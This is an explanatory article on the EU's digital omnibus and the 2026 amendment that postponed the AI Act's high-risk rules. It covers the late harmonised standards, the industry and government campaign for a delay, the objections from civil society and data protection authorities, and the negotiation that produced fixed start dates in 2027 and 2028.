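# The EU's digital omnibus and the fight over delaying the AI Act

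## How the high-risk rules work and why their 2026 start date was in doubt

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. The heaviest, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply, and moved their start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

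Much of the argument over that delay was about industrial policy, but there was also a practical problem. The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards written by other bodies. Those standards were not ready as the start date approached.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples. The law bans practices in the top level outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet a list of requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties towards their users. Most AI on the market falls into the lowest level and faces almost no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI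 models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is one example. A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

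The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law provides for an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's example is an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery. In both cases, most obligations fall on the provider. The recruiter or hospital using the system is a deployer, meaning a professional user, and has lighter duties.

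Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems two years after the Act entered into force and to Annex I systems after three years, as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, explained in 2024.

| Date | What started, or was to start, under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on prohibited practices |
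| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties, and the framework for outside assessment bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the high-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex I systems |

The Act itself sets these dates, so only another EU law could change them. As with any new law, the Commission makes a proposal, and then the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each take a position on it. Negotiators from all three agree on a common text in a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council formally adopt it. This can take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the provisional deal to December 2023 and the Council's final approval to May 2024. The legal date remained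 2 August 2026 until an amendment had gone through all of these stages.

### How a provider shows that it complies

The company that makes the CV-sorting software must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for design, testing and monitoring after sale. The Act states all this in general terms. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

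The vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard can specify which tests to run, what to record and how to judge the outcome. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

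A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, so an authority that doubts a system has to show that it does not comply.

The provider must still carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the system. For most Annex III systems, including the CV software, the provider does this itself by checking its procedures and documentation against the Act. Annex I systems go through the assessment that their own product law prescribes, often with a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, and registers an Annex III system in the EU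 database before putting the system on the market.

Without a harmonised standard, the legal duty is the same, because following standards is voluntary and no provision of the Act delays the requirements until standards are ready. But the provider loses the presumption of conformity. It has to decide for itself what appropriate accuracy means when a machine ranks job applicants, choose the measures and tests, write down its reasons, and be ready to defend them before an authority that may read the law differently. It is hard to dispute that this makes compliance more expensive and less certain, particularly for a small firm with no legal department, but for most systems it is too strong to say that compliance is impossible without standards.

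The lack of standards can also prevent some providers from assessing their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a biometric system may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute for them; otherwise it must go to a notified body. A similar condition applies to manufacturers in Annex I sectors where the product law lets those who follow standards skip an outside assessment. More work therefore goes to notified bodies, and the arrangements for those bodies were also late.

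Article 41 of the Act provides a substitute by allowing the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was not planning any at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance, which helps companies interpret the law but brings no presumption of conformity.

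Companies also could not simply adopt an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that work with AI, but the Commission found it unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement for a quality management system because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed too much from the Act's.

### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible (CENELEC handles electrotechnical subjects), set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards in ten areas, which cover the requirements above and conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that they missed both the initial deadline of April 2025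 and the extended deadline of August 2025, which the Commission set when it revised its request in June 2025.

This was partly because the Commission sent its request seven months before Parliament and Council agreed on the law, so the committee was working from a proposal that was still changing. In June 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one that referred to the Act as adopted, but the first deadline had already passed.

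The drafts also had substantive problems. In February 2025, two months before that deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found fault with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The method is also slow. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and work by consensus, while Commission officials attend as observers and do no drafting. A 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU on the committee's work included requests for national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. These requests seem to suggest that the committee had more comments than it could easily handle, though this is not stated outright.

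In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experienced experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the enquiry, the stage at which national members and the public comment on it, the organisations could skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Even if they met that target, the standards would arrive after 2 August 2026, and the Commission would still have to review and cite them.

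The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which the Act required by 2 February 2026. It published a draft in May and, according to HumanXAI (2026), a website on AI compliance, took comments until 23 June. The guidelines were still a draft when the Irish law firm Arthur Cox wrote about them on 17 June in *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies unsure whether their products were high-risk therefore had no final guidance less than seven weeks before the original start date.

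The member states also contributed to the delay. They had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and set up the system for designating notified bodies, and many of these arrangements came late. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators cited these late arrangements along with the missing standards and concluded that the burden of compliance had become "heavier than expected". The recitals justify a delay the legislators had already chosen, so they are hardly a neutral assessment, but the missed deadlines for the standards are documented. As a stopgap, the regulation lets bodies already designated under the product laws assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions.

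### What was finished by late 2026

EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers, was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act complete by late October 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The Parliament's note of 21 October lists all the other standards as still under development.

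EN 18286 covers the organisation that makes an AI system. It does not set standards for the system's accuracy or the quality of its data. The maker of the CV software can now claim the presumption of conformity for its internal procedures, but must show for itself that it meets the other requirements. Standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity are in preparation, according to a 2026 overview from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

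Two of these, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry as drafts in May 2026. EN 18286 took roughly a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, these two would be ready for citation around the spring of 2027, before the new date for Annex III systems but without leaving companies much time to build to them.

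### The Ombudsman's inquiry into how the standards are written

A standard gains legal force when it is cited, so it matters who writes it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to disclose who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent, that minutes and working documents were not public, and that big technology companies dominated the work. The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first, from 2016, treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the second, from 2024, found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

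The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the judgments do not cover drafts, minutes or lists of members. It had no record of who employed the experts. It also pointed to a questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The complaint had also asked that consultants name their clients, and the figure does not fully answer that request because an independent expert may have clients too.

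The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but the measures of October 2025 made those comments less effective. If a draft passes its enquiry and the organisations skip the formal vote, they deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. They can therefore publish the first version, which companies will build to and authorities will apply, without addressing the comments.

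The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration. It says the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still made a series of suggestions, which she publicised two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). They ask the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open. The Commission is not obliged to follow the suggestions, but if it does, the change could still affect how most of the AI standards are written, because they are unfinished.

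## The campaign for a delay, from the Draghi report to November 2025

The missing standards gave companies and governments a concrete reason to ask for more time. But the campaign grew out of an older and much broader complaint that the EU regulates technology too heavily to keep up with the United States and China. The best-known advocate of this view is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked him for a report on European competitiveness, and he delivered it a year later.

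### Draghi's report and the simplification agenda

Draghi wrote that the EU had around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm later. As an example, he cited the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models above a certain threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already passed. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024) reproduces the passage.

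He also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Lawfare's summary of the report lists the GDPR's limits on storing and processing data among the barriers Draghi identified. He warned that "overlaps and inconsistencies" in the rules could hold back European AI, in a passage quoted by heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He was blunter about the two laws with journalists, telling them "We are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) quotes him as saying "our small businesses" instead.

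The evidence for these claims is weaker than their wording suggests. Counting laws and regulators shows that there are many rules, but not how much they cost anyone. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, adds that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) founded in the EU have moved abroad, mostly to the United States. But companies move for many reasons, some of which have little to do with regulation. According to ANSA's account of the Draghi report, European AI developers look abroad for the large investments they need. The Draghi report's complaints also had little bearing on the start date of the high-risk rules. The computing threshold applies to general-purpose models, and delaying one law would not remove its overlap with another.

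The Commission nevertheless adopted much of Draghi's programme. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, many of his recommendations went into its political guidelines and the mission letters that set each commissioner's tasks. In January 2025 it based its five-year economic roadmap, the Competitiveness Compass, on his analysis. National leaders also called for a "simplification revolution", with drastic cuts to administrative and reporting burdens, in their Budapest Declaration of 8 November 2024. From February 2025 the Commission proposed a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official announcement from mid-2026, lists ten of them, with the digital omnibus as the seventh.

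The Commission did not carry out impact assessments for these packages. It argued that they would take too long when the need was urgent, according to *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. The Commission therefore relied on Draghi's diagnosis for much of the justification that its own analysis would normally have provided.

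### The appeals of June and July 2025

The EU had already "stopped the clock" on sustainability rules by postponing obligations that were already law. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals to do the same with the AI Act. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* (Andrews) reported that EU ministers were divided when they discussed the idea in early June 2025. Jan Kavalirek, Czechia's deputy minister of industry and trade, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simplification but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines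 were not ready in time.

On 23 June, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish parliament's committee on EU affairs that it was confusing for the AI Act to take effect without common standards (Riksdag, 2025). He said Europe risked falling further behind in technology and companies might not offer new products there. He promised to raise the issue at the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, later that week.

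Kristersson first asked for a pause two days after that opening statement, when his office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would raise pausing the Act at the summit (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025). Privacy Daily described him as the first head of government to call for one. In July he sent von der Leyen a list of demands for the coming package, including a "grace period" for the AI Act. MLex later obtained the letter (*Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package*, 2025). Czechia had already backed a two-year delay, and Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported tentative support from Czech and Polish officials.

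Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish healthcare company Kry, began drafting a letter shortly after Kristersson's appeal, according to BeBeez. Dozens of start-ups and investors signed it, and MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) carried it on 1 July. The signatories wanted a pause until the law was clear. They complained in particular about the late code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that shows developers how to meet their obligations.

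On 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published a second letter, titled "Stop the Clock". Its signatories were much more prominent than those of the first, and included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and TotalEnergies. They asked the Commission to propose a "two-year 'clock-stop'" covering both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start within a month.

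Counts of the signatories differ. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reported 46 executives, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* listed 50 organisations. The initiative's page now carries 58 names, a few of them representing trade associations. Euronews (2025) listed Siemens among the signatories, but the name on the letter is Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy, a separate company.

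The signatories said the two years would give companies time to implement the rules properly and allow "further simplification of the new rules". They were therefore asking for time to change the law as well as to comply with it, which goes further than Kristersson's complaint about standards.

### Pressure from the United States

The US government criticised EU technology law publicly, with Vice President JD Vance attacking "excessive" European regulation in February 2025. When the pause came up at the ministers' meeting in June, *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) mentioned mounting pressure from the US government alongside the late standards. A specific US request about the Act is harder to document. Biometric Update quotes a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals that refers to "direct requests from the U.S.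 government" and says Washington had "reportedly" asked Brussels to stop enforcement. This evidence is second-hand, and the commentary opposed giving in to such pressure.

American companies lobbied more visibly, through CCIA Europe. TelecomLive's *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* lists Alphabet, Apple and Meta among its members. The group called for a pause in the same week as Kristersson. Its senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, argued that critical parts of the framework were missing just weeks before rules would start to apply. In June 2025 that was true of the rules for general-purpose AI, which mattered most to the group's largest members, but the high-risk rules were still more than a year away.

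How much American pressure influenced the Commission can only be inferred. Draghi gave some reason to take it seriously when he said in September 2025 that Europe's reliance on the United States for defence was one reason it had accepted a trade deal "largely on American terms". But in July, when it was already under that pressure, the Commission had rejected a pause, and European governments and companies were asking for one for their own reasons. American pressure probably made a delay easier to propose, but the available evidence does not show that it caused one.

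### The Commission's refusal and its change of position

In early July, the Commission told the chief executives that it would not consider a general grace period "at this stage", in the wording of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported that the timetable was unchanged. The rules for general-purpose AI started to apply as planned on 2 August 2025.

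The refusal was less firm on the high-risk rules than it sounded. Virkkunen had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause implementation if standards and guidelines were not going to be ready. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, then missed their extended August deadline.

On 16 September Draghi returned to Brussels to mark a year since his report. In the speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he expressed little concern about the parts of the AI Act already in force. He said the bans had caused no major complications, and the code of practice and the Commission's August guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. But he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". More broadly, he wanted authorities to judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks.

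Draghi's pause would have no obvious end, because it would last until people understood the drawbacks of rules nobody had yet applied. Kristersson's objection, by contrast, would disappear once the standards were finished. Judging systems only after release would also be a different kind of law, since the high-risk chapter relies on checks before sale.

By 29 September the Commission was considering a delay of up to a year for the high-risk rules, according to the SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025). In October CEN and CENELEC set their new target of late 2026, later than the rules' legal start date. In November drafts of the digital omnibus leaked, Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, backed a delay, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November.

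The simplest explanation for the turnaround is that the condition Virkkunen had set in June was met. By autumn, the standards bodies' own timetable confirmed that the standards would not be ready. But the Commission could have kept the date and either written common specifications, the official substitute for standards, or relied on guidance. The simplification agenda and the governments that wanted a delay also contributed to its decision to postpone.

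### The case against postponement

The most organised reply came on 9 July 2025, six days after the chief executives' letter. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* counted 43 associations behind it, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the signatories asked the Commission to implement and enforce the Act in full instead of delaying or reopening it. They also objected to industry citing late standards as a reason for a pause, because they held industry mainly responsible for the standards process. Civil society had long criticised industry's influence over the standards.

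That is a fair point about some of the companies, but it does not explain the whole delay, because the Commission had also ordered the standards before the law was final. It also does not apply to a small software firm that had no expert on the committee. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter on behalf of smaller technology companies, asked the Commission to "get the AI Act timeline right" because most standards would not be finished before the obligations began.

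Some people in the European Parliament took positions between full support for the Act and outright opposition. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari favoured delaying certain parts if standards were late. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German conservative Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still thought the EU should implement the Act as well as it could. He said the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

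A delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because competitors that waited get the same extra months. In June, Virkkunen kept the option of a delay open but acknowledged that discussing it had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thought a pause could help everyone but advised companies to keep working towards compliance.

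### Standards, costs and competitiveness

The campaign conflated three claims that call for different remedies: that companies could not comply without standards, that complying would cost too much, and that regulation explains why Europe is behind in AI.

A delay helps when standards are missing, because a company that guesses wrong about what they will require may have to do the work twice. But missing standards only justify a delay long enough to finish them, have the Commission approve them and let companies build to them. Two years from August 2026 was on the long side, since CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in late 2026.

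It also gave little support to a two-year pause for general-purpose models. The chief executives had lacked the code of practice for those models, but most major developers had signed it by September.

A delay does much less to reduce the cost of compliance. Companies can spend the money later, and good standards may make the work cheaper, but the requirements stay the same. Svenskt Näringsliv (2025), the Swedish employers' confederation, conceded shortly after the Commission's proposal that a pause settles when the rules will apply but not how.

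Discussions of compliance costs usually start with the Commission's own estimate from April 2021, when it proposed the Act. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking conformity would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. These figures are for an average system under the 2021 proposal, which Parliament and the Council later changed, and they could not account for the cost of meeting standards that did not yet exist. A small company that has to set up a quality management system from nothing for a single product would presumably pay a much larger share.

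Draghi's figure is about the GDPR, not the AI Act. He said in his September speech that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU firms compared with American ones. Bruegel did not dispute the number but objected to treating it as a sign of inefficiency. The GDPR requires companies to process no more personal data than they need, so it makes data more expensive by design.

Some of the AI Act's compliance costs come from poor drafting or duplicated paperwork, and legislators can remove them without making anyone less safe. Others are inherent in the protection the Act provides. Bruegel cites a 2022 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised financial costs by 8 to 10 per cent. Retail predictions are not generally high-risk under the Act, so the percentage does not carry over to hiring or credit. But the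 study shows why the total cost of regulation is a poor guide to how much could safely be cut.

The case for a delay is weakest where it blames regulation for Europe's lag in AI. Europe was behind in 2024, when, by Draghi's count, the United States produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU 3. European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion that year, against $80.8 billion for American ones, according to figures Bruegel uses. But the high-risk rules did not yet apply to any company, so they could have contributed to the lag only if companies acted in anticipation of them. Some probably did, since technology firms appear to have held back a few AI features in Europe partly because of the Act, but this seems unlikely to account for such a large gap.

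In his 2024 report, as heise online summarised it, Draghi attributed America's strength in AI mainly to its giant cloud companies, their partnerships with developers such as OpenAI, and the availability of venture capital. A year later he pointed out that industrial electricity cost on average more than twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Bruegel concluded that regulation was only one possible contributor to Europe's problems and "probably not the most important". CERRE, a think tank that studies regulation, also concluded in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) that regulatory reform would not be enough to make Europe competitive.

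Draghi's complaint about overlapping laws has better support. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, an October 2025 study for the European Parliament, found that the EU's digital laws are well targeted individually but too complex in combination. A company that has to assess the same system under both the AI Act and the GDPR would have the same problem in 2027 as in 2026. Fixing it meant changing what the laws require, and the Commission put such changes in the same package as the delay.

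## The Commission's proposal, its opponents and the negotiation

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented two main proposals, alongside a smaller plan for digital "business wallets". The AI omnibus amended the AI Act and contained the delay. The data omnibus amended EU rules on data protection, privacy, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. Because the two were separate, Parliament and the Council could pass the AI omnibus before 2 August 2026 without first agreeing on the data omnibus.

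The data omnibus is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, partly to make it easier to train AI. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition and preferred national portals for reporting cyber incidents over the single EU portal the Commission had proposed. But Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that they would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object. The member states also rejected a plan to let users set their cookie preferences once, for instance in their browser. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament expects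 to agree its own position in February 2027, and the trilogue can start only after that.

### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision and to Annex I systems 12 months after it. If the Commission adopted no decision, or adopted one too late, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

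If the decision had come on 1 March 2027, a provider of CV-sorting software, which is an Annex III system, would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the final date of 2 December. Without a decision, the rules would have applied from the final date even if the standards were still missing. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the six months would have ended after the final date.

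The proposal did not define "adequate" or require any particular standard to be finished, so the Commission could in principle have relied on guidelines alone. The Commission would also have been judging its own progress, since it writes the guidelines and decides when to cite a standard.

A later start date would also give providers more time to put exempt high-risk systems on the market. The AI Act's grace period exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. Under the proposal, a provider that had sold a single unit before that date could keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply by 2 August 2030.

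### The savings and the missing impact assessment

The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million in administrative costs. It promoted the whole package as saving €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), so most of the promised savings were to come from the other proposals. The AI omnibus figure is an initial estimate of savings on paperwork and does not include the value of any harm that the high-risk rules would have prevented during the delay.

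The Commission did not make an impact assessment, which would normally have compared the costs and benefits of several ways of solving the problem. It had defended its earlier omnibus packages as urgent, but this time it argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and only helped to carry out rules already agreed at political level, so there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". A staff working document set out the reasoning and expected savings instead. The Commission also pointed to its consultations, including a call for evidence in autumn 2025 that drew 513 responses.

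This did not satisfy the critics. In November 2026, Turki (2026) still noted the lack of a comprehensive assessment in *Digitaler Omnibus*, published on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. The German government, which generally favours simplification, had wanted an assessment of the changes to the cookie rules. Government sources told Rudl that the lack of one was one reason the government was dissatisfied with the Council's position on the data omnibus.

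The Commission's answer is reasonable for the proposal's minor corrections, such as a list of codes describing which AI systems a notified body may assess, but it is hard to accept for the delay. A fixed date was an obvious alternative to a movable one, and Parliament and the Council chose it within a little over four months. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or one limited to the requirements that still lacked standards.

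### Objections and replies

Rudl reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups attacked the whole package as the biggest step backwards for fundamental digital rights. The unions' best-documented concern is about the data omnibus. The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study, which Turki described in November 2026, that it would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR to request their data and defend their rights at work. The AI half of the package also matters to workers because Annex III lists hiring among its uses.

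In mid-April 2026, more than 40 organisations wrote to Parliament specifically about the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), they argued that the changes would weaken protection of fundamental rights, particularly where companies and authorities use AI in schools, in medicine and for biometric identification.

The EU's data protection authorities were less hostile to the proposal and more precise in their criticism. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the two bodies supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement but opposed several of the means (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

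One of these was about providers that decide their system is not high-risk even though it falls in an Annex III area. The Commission wanted them to keep documenting that judgement but stop registering the system in the public EU database. The authorities warned that this would give providers an incentive to claim the exemption without good reason, to avoid public scrutiny. The Commission argued that registration is a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk, and that national authorities could still ask for the documents. But an authority can only request documents for a system it knows exists, and job applicants or journalists could not request them at all. Parliament and the Council both restored a simplified form of registration.

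The authorities also objected to letting providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. They wanted to limit this to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The Commission replied in effect that systems outside the high-risk class can discriminate too, and that its proposal included safeguards. A company may be unable to tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The legislators kept the wider permission but allowed such processing only where strictly necessary.

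The authorities were concerned about the delay because AI was developing so fast. They asked Parliament and the Council to keep it as short as possible, rather than reject it outright, and to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as transparency. The Commission maintained that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since it altered neither which systems the Act covers nor the substantive requirements they must meet. That does not answer an objection about timing, because someone rejected by hiring software in early 2027 does not benefit from requirements that start that December.

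The Commission also replied with its familiar argument that the rules could not work properly while standards and national authorities were missing. That argument holds only if the EU uses the extra time to put them in place.

### Why the movable date became a fixed one

The Council, then chaired by Cyprus, agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It kept most of the proposal but replaced the movable date with fixed ones, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Two parliamentary committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). On 19 March EU leaders urged both institutions to keep making progress on simplification, as the Council of the EU later noted. The full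 Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

Parliament and the Council both chose 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reason. The Cypriot presidency also promised greater legal certainty, in a statement that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, republished as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

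The movable date would have been awkward to plan for. A software company budgeting in late 2026 could not have known whether it had to comply by the following summer or by December. Once the Commission announced its decision, the company would have had only six months to finish its documentation and tests. It might also have disagreed with the Commission about whether the available guidance was adequate.

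However, the fixed dates were the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Parliament and the Council removed the uncertainty by giving every company the maximum delay, and critics who wanted the rules to start sooner lost the only part of the proposal that could have allowed it. They probably lost little in practice, because only one standard was complete by late October 2026, and the Commission would probably have had to rely heavily on its own guidelines to start the rules much before December 2027. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them, as they would have under the Commission's final dates.

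### The dispute over industrial products

Once the dates were agreed, AI in regulated products became the main obstacle. The dispute was about the structure of Annex I, which has two sections. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the 12 laws in Section A, including those on medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts. A manufacturer has to show in a combined assessment that its product meets both the AI Act and the product law. Section B covers sectors such as civil aviation, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law.

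According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move its laws to Section B. The maker of an AI-based diagnostic device would then have had to comply only with the Medical Devices Regulation. Any remaining AI-specific protection would have depended on what the Commission wrote into the medical device rules, and when.

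The main supporters of this change outside Parliament were German. Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed looser rules for industrial AI, arguing that sectoral laws already covered many of the products, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", according to Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The industry association DigitalEurope also supported the change, and its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that getting the reform right would avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. That is more than 70 times the Commission's highest estimate of the savings from its own proposal. The two figures measure different things, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not explain hers in that statement, so her figure is weak evidence of the cost of overlap.

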